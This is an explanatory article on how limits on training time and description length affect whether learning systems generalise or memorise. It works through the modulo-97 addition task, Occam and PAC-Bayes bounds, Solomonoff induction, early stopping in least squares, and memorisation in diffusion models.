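# How limits on training time and description length shape what learning systems generalise

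## What are training time, description length and generalisation?

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A system generalises when it performs correctly on cases that were not in its training data. It memorises when it fits the training examples one by one, in a way that does not help with new cases. Both kinds of system can perform identically on the training data. Whether a system generalises or memorises depends partly on limits on its training time, its computation and its description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe its solution. The difference matters because a system that has learned a procedure and one that has stored answers may behave differently as soon as conditions change.

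### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer assigns a probability to each possible answer. The weights start out random, so the network's answers before training are random too.

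Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the network's probabilities match the correct answers. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each such move is called a step. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, so one pass over the data takes many steps. Training time means the number of steps or passes, not hours.

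A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual routine, which is to fit the training data and then estimate the error on new cases from held-back data. The error on the held-back data is the test error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that the standard theory of this routine assumes that training cases and new cases come independently from the same source. If the source changes, a low test error is much weaker evidence that the network will do well on new cases.

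A large gap between the two errors indicates overfitting. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with curves. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points with distinct x-values, but if the points contain measurement noise, the curve follows the noise and typically misses the next point badly. A third-degree curve with small errors usually predicts better. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review of the field, notes that people often use "overfitting" for both a suspiciously close fit and the bad predictions they expect to follow, as if the two always occurred together. Interpolation is a more neutral word for fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels.

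Regularisation is anything in training that limits how closely or intricately a model fits its data. Weight decay, the most common kind, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Early stopping, another kind, ends training before the model fits the data as closely as it could.

### Counting in bits

Description length measures the difference between storing data and summarising it. If a sender and a receiver agree in advance on how probable each message is, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, and one of eight equally likely outcomes takes 3. An outcome that the shared model had put at 99 per cent takes only about 0.015 bits, because the receiver already expected it. Grünwald explains that every probability distribution yields a code with these lengths (up to rounding),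 and every code yields a distribution. A model that gives the data a higher probability therefore also gives it a shorter code. The loss that most classification networks minimise is, up to the choice of logarithm, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels using the network's predicted probabilities.

No code can shorten every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so for any code fixed in advance, the chance of compressing n coin tosses by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. Compression succeeds only when the data have some regularity to exploit. For example, a string that repeats 0001 for ten thousand bits shrinks to a one-line program.

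The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a way of choosing between models. Its simplest form is the two-part code. Alice knows the labels of a dataset, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. She first sends a hypothesis H, then whatever Bob still needs in order to recover the data D given that hypothesis. The total is

L(H) + L(D|H)

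and MDL picks the hypothesis that makes it smallest. A very crude hypothesis is cheap to send but leaves many errors to correct. One that stores every label leaves nothing to correct and costs as much as the labels did.

For L(D|H) there is an obvious code, the −log₂ p one. L(H) is harder, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. With neural networks the difficulty is acute. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point out that writing out every weight at uniform cost makes large networks look absurdly complex, although other methods can often compress them heavily. (Some codes avoid writing out the weights at all, among them the prequential code, which sends the labels piece by piece, each piece encoded by a model trained on the pieces before it.)

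The most general answer is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal programming language U. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

For a function f, K(f) is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes f. Switching programming languages changes the value by at most a constant, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of the program. That constant does not grow with the data, but for a small dataset it can outweigh everything else. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so K is not computable. K also ignores running time, so a ten-line program that needs a billion years to finish still counts as short. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Kolmogorov complexity assumes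 an observer with unlimited computing power.

### A table and a rule: addition modulo 97

In addition modulo 97, you add two numbers between 0 and 96 and subtract 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 90 + 10 gives 3. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) made this and similar operations a standard test for neural networks. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that revealed neither its digits nor its place in the order, so the network could learn about the symbols only from how they combine. The task resembles filling in a half-empty Sudoku grid.

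The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. To someone who doesn't know the rule, each of the 97 possible answers is equally likely, so an entry takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6, bits to record, and the whole table takes roughly 62,000 bits. The rule is much shorter. In the programming language Python, it can be written as `lambda x,y:(x+y)%97`, which is 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits a character. With some allowance for overheads, the rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits.

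A learner trained on a random half of the table can store those entries, which takes about 31,000 bits, or find the rule. One solution in between is to use only the fact that x + y equals y + x and store each mirrored pair once. The learner then gets a held-out entry right whenever its mirror image was in the training half.

| What the learner holds | Approximate bits | Held-out entries correct |
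|---|---|---|
| Each training entry separately | 31,000 | about 1% (guessing) |
| Training entries, mirrored pairs stored once | 23,000 | about half |
| The rule | a few hundred | all |

The exact length of the rule depends on the language used to describe it, but a different language is unlikely to reverse a gap of about a hundredfold. The gap also depends on how much of the table the learner gets. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on a fifth of it, or 1,882 entries. Storing those entries takes only about 12,400 bits, while the rule's length doesn't change. If the rule takes 300 bits, it is shorter than the stored entries once there are at least 46 of them.

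That figure applies to codes and does not predict how networks will behave. Power and colleagues used a network with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. At 32 bits each, these take up nearly 13 million bits, which is ample room for the table. Gradient descent also does not always find a short rule when one exists. The operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 takes only a few more characters to write than addition, but their networks memorised the training examples and never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

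### The random-label experiment

The older theory of learning used capacity, roughly the range of labellings that a class of models can fit, to explain why fitting the training data should help with new cases. If the class is too limited to fit every labelling, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the central theorem, which is that a class of models has finite capacity if and only if it comes with a general guarantee that training error will track true error. For a given amount of data, the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

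Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explained little about the networks people were using. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every label with a random one. An image network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set but scored 9.78 per cent on test images, which is about chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, and it scored 85.75 per cent on test images without weight decay or random cropping and 89.05 per cent with both. On ImageNet, which has well over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels without any retuning of the training procedure.

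Random labels have no description much shorter than themselves, so the weights of the CIFAR10 network must have stored about 166,000 bits of arbitrary information (50,000 labels at 3.3 bits each). The same gradient descent procedure that fit the true labels also fit the random ones, and took only a small constant factor longer. We therefore can't rescue the capacity argument by assuming that gradient descent reaches only a modest part of what a network could represent.

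These networks could have stored the real labels too, but something made them generalise, and the experiment does not identify what. It shows that they could easily memorise labels, but it does not show that they did so when the labels were real.

Ten years later, researchers still disagree about how much remains unexplained. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions behaves in just this way, and that decades-old theory already accounts for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorem concerns the simplicity of whole classes of models, and that its guarantee does not extend to a single trained model just because that model is called "simple". Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, still list the generalisation of such oversized networks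 as a fundamental question.

### Steps, training compute and compute per answer

"More compute" can mean several things, and arguments about generalisation go wrong when they slide from one to another. The number of training steps is the simplest quantity. Total training compute also depends on the size of the network and of the batches. For language models a common approximation, used for instance in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), is

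C ≈ 6 × N × B × S

where N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens (word fragments or other symbols) in a batch, S the number of steps, and C a count of arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to run the network forwards and about four to compute the gradient. The research organisation Epoch AI works through an example with 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, which comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A network twice the size, trained for the same 300,000 steps, would need about twice the compute for exactly the same training time.

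Compute per answer is the number of operations a trained network performs to produce one answer. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token. Compute per answer can grow without further training. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) considers a model with 8 billion parameters that writes 8,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers. By the rule of thumb, that reasoning adds more than 10¹⁴ operations to a single answer.

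Power and colleagues' standard training budget for the modulo-97 network was 100,000 steps, in batches of up to 512 equations. With half the table used for training, that is nearly 11,000 passes over the same 4,700 or so entries. Each answer takes a few million operations, whether the weights hold a table or a rule. A cap on compute per answer therefore works less directly than a cap on bits. It excludes procedures that need more successive operations than the network has layers for, but it still allows lookup.

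Different limits may therefore favour different solutions. A cap on description length favours the rule in this example by a wide margin, provided that training can find it. A cap on compute per answer may favour the table, since looking up a stored answer is quick however long it would take to calculate. A cap on training steps could favour either, because it may end training before the network has stored its examples or before it has found the rule. Power and colleagues saw networks fit the half of a table they were trained on long before they could fill in the rest.

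## Why should a rule with a short description work on new cases?

A learner can reach zero training error on thousands of entries of the modulo-97 table either by learning the rule or by memorising the answers. There is more reason to trust the rule because there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that a wrong one would fit thousands of independent examples by chance. Learning theorists turn this argument into a guarantee called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

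### The Occam bound

A single rule that gives the wrong answer in a share ε of all cases gets one randomly drawn example right with probability 1 − ε. It gets n independent examples all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). For example, a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases has about one chance in 38,000 of getting 100 examples all right.

A learner does not test just one rule, though. It searches through a great many and keeps one that fits, and with enough candidates some wrong rule will get through by luck. The calculation therefore has to include the number of candidates. Before seeing any data, fix a code for rules in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and write L(h) for the number of bits in the codeword of rule h. Such codes obey Kraft's inequality, which Yang and colleagues also use as a starting point:

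Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1

The sum runs over all rules, so it limits how many can have short codewords. A code can give ten-bit codewords to at most 1,024 rules, and if it uses all 1,024, it has no codewords of any length left for other rules.

Next, give each rule its own error threshold, which is higher for rules with longer codewords:

ε(h) = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

Here d is the risk of being misled that we are willing to accept. Putting this threshold into e^(−εn) gives d × 2^(−L(h)), so a rule whose error exceeds its threshold fits all n examples with at most that probability. By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most d over all the rules. With probability at least 1 − d, then, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

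error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

The guarantee covers all rules at once, so it does not matter how the learner found its rule or how many others it tried.

For the modulo-97 table, take n = 4,704 independent draws and d = 0.01. A rule of 300 bits contributes 300 × 0.693, or about 208, to the numerator, and ln 100 adds 4.6. Dividing by 4,704 gives an error of at most about 4.5 per cent. The 300 bits are an illustrative length for a short program plus some overhead, not the length of a rule extracted from a network. For a table of 31,000 bits, the formula gives 457 per cent, which is no guarantee.

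More data would not give the table a guarantee, because each stored answer takes 6.6 bits and the guarantee disappears once a description takes more than about 1.44 bits per example. The rule's length stays the same as the examples accumulate, so doubling the examples halves its bound. Increasing the confidence by reducing d from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound only from 4.5 to 4.7 per cent.

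Independent draws sometimes repeat an entry, whereas Power and colleagues used a random half of the table, with no repeats. After 4,704 independent draws, a learner would have seen about 3,700 different entries, or 39 per cent of the table. A rule that fits those entries can make mistakes only on the other 61 per cent, where the bound on its error rate is about 7.4 per cent.

A solution without a guarantee can still get new cases right. The 23,000-bit table of mirrored pairs also has no guarantee, yet it fills in about half of the held-out entries.

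The derivation so far requires a perfect fit. Wilson gives a version for rules that make some training errors:

error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

The square root makes this version weaker. For the 300-bit rule with no training errors, the bound rises from 4.5 to 15 per cent.

### Solomonoff, Rissanen and PAC-Bayes

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single method that would learn to predict any sequence with a computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the central idea as a weighted average of predictors. Every computable predictor i starts with a weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. After each new symbol, the method multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights. Predictors that did well gain influence, and a predictor loses all its weight only if it gave probability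 0 to a symbol that occurred.

If the loss on each symbol is −log₂ p, the number of bits needed to encode it, then on every sequence, however long,

total loss of the average − total loss of predictor i ≤ −log₂ w(i)

The result holds because the average gives the whole sequence at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's weight, so a 300-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰. The average then loses at most 300 bits more than that program over the entire sequence. Guessing one entry of the modulo-97 table adds 6.6 bits of loss, so 300 bits is the loss from about 45 guesses. Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require independent examples.

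However, no one can run the method, for a reason Sterkenburg traces to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and picking the less favoured bit. So no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern.

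Jorma Rissanen, who developed MDL from the late 1970s, gave up universality to make the method computable. He replaced the collection of all programs with a chosen family of models whose code lengths can be calculated. The method selects the model that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), so an extra bit in the description of the model is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than a bit. For neural networks, as Yang and colleagues point out, someone must also choose how precisely to encode the weights. Coarsely rounded weights take fewer bits but may fit the data worse, so the rounding affects which network the method selects.

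PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the Occam bound from one rule to a spread of rules. Choose a probability distribution P over rules before seeing the data, and any distribution Q afterwards. With probability at least 1 − d,

average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/d)) / 2n)

The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q. It measures how far the data have moved the learner away from P. If Q contains a single rule, with probability 2^(−L) under P, the divergence is L ln 2 and the result is almost the same as Wilson's formula. If instead 2¹⁰⁰ different rules of 300 bits all fit perfectly and Q spreads evenly over them, the divergence falls from 300 ln 2 to 200 ln 2, and the bound for the modulo-97 example from 15.2 to 12.5 per cent. Wilson explains that when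 any of these rules will do, the bits of code that would single one out can carry some other message. This matters for neural networks because many different settings of the weights compute nearly the same function.

### The shortest network that fits

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) applied the counting argument directly to neural networks. They defined a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops, and showed how to translate any of its programs into a network. Each variable becomes a node, and each simple statement becomes one or two layers. A loop becomes a block of identical layers, repeated enough times for the longest possible run, with a switch that stops the block from changing anything after the loop ends. The repetition adds little to the description length, because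 the description can include the block once, followed by the number of copies. For a program with S statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most a constant times S³V² log B.

If a program of this kind produced the labels, the network with the shortest description that fits the examples can be no longer than the translated program, which also fits them. Only a limited number of networks are that short, and one that disagrees with the program on a share ε of cases will match it on all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The shortest network therefore probably agrees with the program on nearly all cases. Chatterjee and Sudijono bound its average error by a constant times S³V² ln B / n.

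The main example is recognising prime numbers. A program can test a number by multiplying every pair of whole numbers from 2 up to that number and checking whether any product equals it, which takes 11 statements and 9 variables. If the examples are n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled "prime" or "not prime", the shortest network that fits them misclassifies a new number with probability of order (ln N)/n. Nobody has to design the network to detect primes. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error of about 1/ln N. The guarantee improves on that once n is much larger than (ln N)².

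For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, but "of order" omits large constants, including S³V², which is nearly 108,000. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the guarantee would beat always answering "not prime" only after about 93 million examples. The theorem is better evidence that the argument works in principle than that it explains learning from realistic amounts of data.

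Chatterjee and Sudijono also consider wrong labels. The shortest network that fits every label must store the wrong ones as exceptions, and their bound on its error rises in proportion to the share of wrong labels. In another of their examples, all the training numbers are composite by chance, and the shortest network labels every number "not prime". The only method they offer for finding the shortest network is brute-force search, and they state that the theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent.

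### The choice of language

All these results depend on a code that someone has to choose, and a badly chosen one can give anything a short description. Suppose that in some language the one-bit program 0 prints the learner's stored half of the modulo-97 table and answers 0 for every missing entry, while every other program is a 1 followed by its usual text. The table then takes 1 bit and the rule takes 301. With L = 1, the Occam bound puts the table's error at no more than 0.1 per cent, but the table actually gets about 99 per cent of the unseen entries wrong.

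The mistake is choosing the language after seeing the data. Someone designing it beforehand would have had to guess thousands of answers correctly for the built-in table to fit. The proof requires only that the language be fixed in advance, not that it be natural or elegant. Wilson adds that the language need not have played any part in training. If it suits the trained model badly, the bound still holds but is loose.

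The guarantee can become very loose if the description language changes. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits the difference in description length between two languages to a constant, but that constant can be large. If it is 6,500 bits, because one language needs a long preamble before it can express arithmetic, the 300-bit rule takes 6,800 bits and 4,704 examples give it no guarantee. Getting back to 4.5 per cent would take more than 104,000 draws, eleven times as many as the table has entries. Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language, as the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, but the data may run out before then.

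Everyday programming languages differ much less on a task like this. The 19-character Python program for the table uses the remainder operator `%`. Without it, a programmer could write `lambda x,y:x+y-97*(x+y>96)`, which has 26 characters. This increases the program's length from 152 to 208 bits and its bound from 2.3 to 3.2 per cent. But people designed Python with arithmetic in mind, so the agreement partly reflects what programmers expected to need. We have less reason to expect ordinary languages to provide a short description of a task that nobody anticipated.

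Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls the dependence on a language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since on finite data one could choose a language to match any notion of simplicity. He mentions that Ebtekar and colleagues propose, as a remedy, measuring the length of programs that can access all the information already available. The language is then no longer arbitrary, but a rule's length depends on what the observer already knows.

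Counting parameters instead of bits does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α. Choosing α suitably lets such a curve separate any number of well-chosen points into two groups in any way. The digits of α encode the grouping, so fitting n arbitrary yes-or-no labels requires about n bits of α.

### No free lunch

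Even a sensible code doesn't help if no short rule fits the data. The random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave to CIFAR10 take about 3.3 bits each under any encoding, well above the 1.44 bits per example at which the Occam guarantee disappears. Whether a short rule exists depends on the data, so it can't be established by a theorem about codes.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made well known in the 1990s, show that a preference for short rules predicts new cases no better than a preference for long ones when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose that a learner has seen half of a 97-by-97 table and that every way of filling in the other half is equally likely. Then every learner, including one that knows addition, gets on average one in 97 of the unseen entries right.

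This is consistent with the Occam bound. If a table is completely random, the chance that some 300-bit rule fits half of it is less than one in 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰. A rule that did fit would still be useless for the other half, but the bound limits the probability of such an accident to d. Finding a short rule that fits is therefore strong evidence that the table is not completely random.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no free lunch theorems have little practical force because real datasets share a great deal of structure. Almost all long strings are incompressible, but such strings are rare in the problems people care about. A preference for low complexity is enough to learn from data of low complexity. Wilson recommends combining this preference with a flexible model to build a general-purpose learner. Rathmanner and Hutter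 (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make the broader philosophical case for Solomonoff's method as a formal account of inductive reasoning.

Sterkenburg is more cautious. Assuming that a computable process generates the data is very general, but it is still an assumption about the world. One can avoid it by claiming only that the weighted average of predictors does nearly as well as any computable competitor. However, the proof of that claim works for any set of weights. Predictors that start with large weights get small penalties whether their programs are short or long, so the proof doesn't justify giving the large weights to short programs.

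### From classes of models to a single model

Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise a popular explanation of why large networks generalise. According to this explanation, training favours some of the many networks that fit the data, the favoured networks are simple, and simple networks generalise. They accept that training must favour something, but object that no theorem supports the last claim the way one supports the older advice to use a simple class of models.

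In the classical theorem, "simple" describes a whole class of models, and the individual models in it can be as complicated as you like. Suppose that before seeing any data, someone writes down 1,000 random tables, each of which takes about 62,000 bits to describe. If one of them fits 4,704 independent draws from the real table, then with 99 per cent confidence its error is at most (ln 1,000 + ln 100)/4,704, or about 0.24 per cent. This is a much better guarantee than the one for the 300-bit rule, even though the random table has no pattern.

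The classical advice also does not assume that the truth is simple. If the chosen class contains no good model, the training error will usually be high and the user will find out. The newer explanation lacks this safeguard, because the networks in question perfectly fit whatever data they are trained on. It has to assume that, among perfect fits, the ones that are simple in some particular language also predict new cases correctly. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantial claim about the world whose authority comes from the name of Occam's razor.

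A defender of the newer explanation can cite the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds, which do apply to an individual trained network. A researcher can train a network by any method, compress it with a code chosen beforehand, and calculate a guarantee about its performance on new cases. Wilson notes that researchers have obtained meaningful guarantees this way for models with billions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge such results but reply that the guarantees are strong only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is again an assumption about the learning problem.

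Both sides are right, but about different questions. If a network fits its data and compresses well, the bound is a sound reason to trust it on new cases from the same source, even if we don't also assume that the world is simple. The bound doesn't explain why such a network existed or why gradient descent found it. The example of the 1,000 tables also shows that brevity matters only because it places a rule on a short list that someone drew up in advance. Once the tables are on such a list, each table's position serves as a ten-bit code for it.

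Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible reasons why short descriptions so often fit, without endorsing any. The world might be simple, though they doubt that such a broad claim explains much. People might produce simple patterns through the way they select, label and organise data. Or different domains might have their own regularities, such as the characteristic statistics of natural images, in which case a preference that works in one domain might fail in another. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that a common network design was close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

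A short rule works on new cases of addition modulo 97 because the experimenters generated the labels with a short program. Chatterjee and Sudijono also assume in their theorem that a short program generates the labels. Nobody has a short program that labels photographs, so for photographs the argument depends on how compressible the trained networks are.

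## How does stopping training early keep a network from memorising?

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels were large enough to memorise all 50,000 of them. Stopping training early can prevent memorisation even in a network that large, if patterns shared by many examples take fewer steps to learn than the details of single examples. Researchers can calculate both times in simple models and have measured them in diffusion models, which generate images.

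### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping relies on examples held back from training, called the validation set. At regular intervals, such as after each pass over the training data, the person training the network saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and measures its error on the validation set. Suppose the validation error after each of six passes is 20, 14, 11, 12, 13 and 15 per cent, while the training error keeps falling. The person would keep the third checkpoint because it has the lowest validation error. Validation errors fluctuate, so people usually wait for several checks without improvement before they stop.

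The validation error of the winning checkpoint is slightly too optimistic, because the checkpoint wins partly by luck. The counting argument behind the Occam bound shows how large this effect can be. It applies because training does not use the validation set, so we can treat the checkpoints as fixed before the validation set is seen. With 10,000 validation examples, we can be 99 per cent confident that the true error of a single checkpoint is at most 1.5 percentage points above its validation error. For the best of 100 checkpoints, the margin is 2.1 points. A separate test set, used only once at the end, makes the larger margin unnecessary.

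Early stopping is older than modern deep learning. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces it to 1989 work on neural networks and to 1974 work in applied mathematics on equations whose solutions are very sensitive to errors in the data.

### Fast and slow directions in least squares

Least squares is a simple setting in which we can calculate the effect of stopping exactly. A model predicts each label as a weighted sum of input features. Write X for the table of features, with one row for each of n examples, y for the labels and β for the weights. If the weights start at zero and the steps are very small, gradient descent on half the average squared error follows

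dβ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xβ) / n

Here t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so with a step size of 0.1, 50 steps give t = 5.

The matrix XᵀX/n has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue v, which measures how strongly the training inputs vary along that direction. The equation separates into one equation per direction. If b is the model's current weight along a direction and b* is the value that fits the training data best, then

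db/dt = v(b* − b), so b(t) = b*(1 − e^(−vt))

Gradient descent has therefore learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the final value by time t. For v = 1, it has learned 99 per cent by t = 5. For v = 0.01, it has learned only 5 per cent by then and does not reach 99 per cent until t = 500.

Noise also causes the most error in the slow directions. Random label errors of variance σ² add σ²/(nv) to the variance of b*. This contribution is σ²/n for v = 1 and 100σ²/n for v = 0.01, because the weight is hard to estimate from inputs that hardly vary. Stopping at t = 5 reduces the noise contribution in the slow direction to 0.24σ²/n. By t = 500, it has grown to nearly 99σ²/n.

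Stopping at t = 5 also discards 95 per cent of any real signal in the slow direction. The sum of the two kinds of error is lower at t = 5 than at t = 500 only if the square of the true weight in that direction is below about 109σ²/n. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the true weight has to be smaller than about 0.33. Early stopping therefore helps when most of the signal lies in directions along which the inputs vary a lot, but the calculation does not guarantee that the signal lies there.

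### How close is this to weight decay?

Ridge regression is the least-squares counterpart of weight decay. It trains to the end but adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of b* in each direction. Setting λ = 1/t makes it behave much like early stopping:

| Eigenvalue v | Time t | Learned with early stopping | Kept by ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
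| 1 | 5 | 99% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 500 | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 99% | 83% |

The two fractions can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, and no choice of λ makes them agree in every direction. Ridge matches early stopping for v = 1 at t = 5 when λ = 0.0068. With that λ, ridge keeps 60 per cent of b* for v = 0.01, while early stopping has learned only 5 per cent.

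Ali and colleagues show that early stopping is exactly equivalent to penalising each direction by v/(e^(vt) − 1), where v is the direction's strength and t is the training time. At t = 5, the penalty is 0.0068 for v = 1 and 0.195 for v = 0.01, whereas ridge applies 0.2 to both. Early stopping therefore barely penalises strong directions and penalises weak ones about as much as ridge does.

In practice, the difference between early stopping and ridge regression matters little. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, for any features and any stopping time t. If we choose the best t and the best λ, and average over true weights with no preferred direction, the ratio of the errors lies between 1 and 1.22.

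### Why shared patterns come first

The strong directions tend to be the ones that many training examples share. Suppose a training set has 5,000 examples, and one feature equals 1 in half of them. Each example also has a private feature that equals 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. The direction for the shared feature has an eigenvalue of about 0.5, and the directions for the private features have eigenvalues of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Gradient descent learns 99 per cent of the shared pattern by t = 10 but takes until t = 25,000 to learn as much of the private features. A wrong label on a single example contradicts the shared pattern, so the model can fit it only through that example's private feature, which it learns late.

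The gap arises because the loss is an average over n examples, so each has a weight of 1/n. Doubling the number of examples halves the influence of each one and so doubles the time needed to fit details unique to a single example. The time to learn the shared pattern stays the same, because half of the examples still contribute to it.

A neural network's features change during training, so its eigenvalues change too, unlike the fixed ones here. Experiments nevertheless found that networks learn in a similar order. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise, using handwritten digits and the CIFAR10 photographs. On real data, the networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised. Regularisation could slow memorisation without hurting what the networks learned from real data.

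*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes similar results from earlier theoretical work on deep networks without nonlinear operations. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late in training. Other researchers found that ordinary networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Storing an exception usually requires the network's output to change sharply around one training example, so spectral bias delays memorisation.

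*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates the same idea with a curve built from Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree. With the usual scaling, the eigenvalue for degree k is proportional to 1/(2k + 1), so gradient descent takes 21 times as long to learn the degree-ten component as the constant one. Rescaling the polynomials changes these speeds, so the order of learning depends partly on how the model represents its inputs. A network's architecture can also favour simple functions for other reasons.

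For image classifiers, the gap between the two times may be modest, since Zhang and colleagues' networks did not need much longer to fit random labels than true ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) measured how many passes over the data a wide network needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on its training set. This number followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples, so with more data the network needed to see each example fewer times. But a pass over a larger dataset takes more steps, so with a fixed batch size B, the total number of steps, (an + b)/B, still grows with n.

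### What a diffusion model learns if training never stops

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, the programmer adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. The network is in effect learning the score, which is the direction of change that most quickly makes a given noisy image more probable.

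A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only copies of its training images. If those were the only images in the world, the best way to clean up a slightly noisy image would be to return the training image it came from, so the model would pull every noisy image towards a training image. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, generalised despite fitting its training data perfectly.

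Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that, in most practical settings, a diffusion model's training loss and test loss cannot both be small unless the size of the training set grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Each loss is measured as the distance from its own ideal score. They also trained U-Nets, a common type of image network, to convergence on part of CIFAR10. As the networks got larger, their output went from poor images to good new ones and then to copies of training images.

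The least-squares argument for stopping early was that it avoids fitting noise in the labels. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reason does not apply to diffusion models. With long enough training, the network approaches the score of the training set, which contains almost no noise in high dimensions. That score precisely describes the training images, and training has to stop before the network reaches it for the network to produce new ones.

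### How long do diffusion models take to memorise faces?

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to produce good images and when they begin to copy their training images. Their training sets contained between 128 and 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. They trained the main network, a U-Net with 4 million parameters, by stochastic gradient descent for at least 2 million steps, and for 11 million with the largest set.

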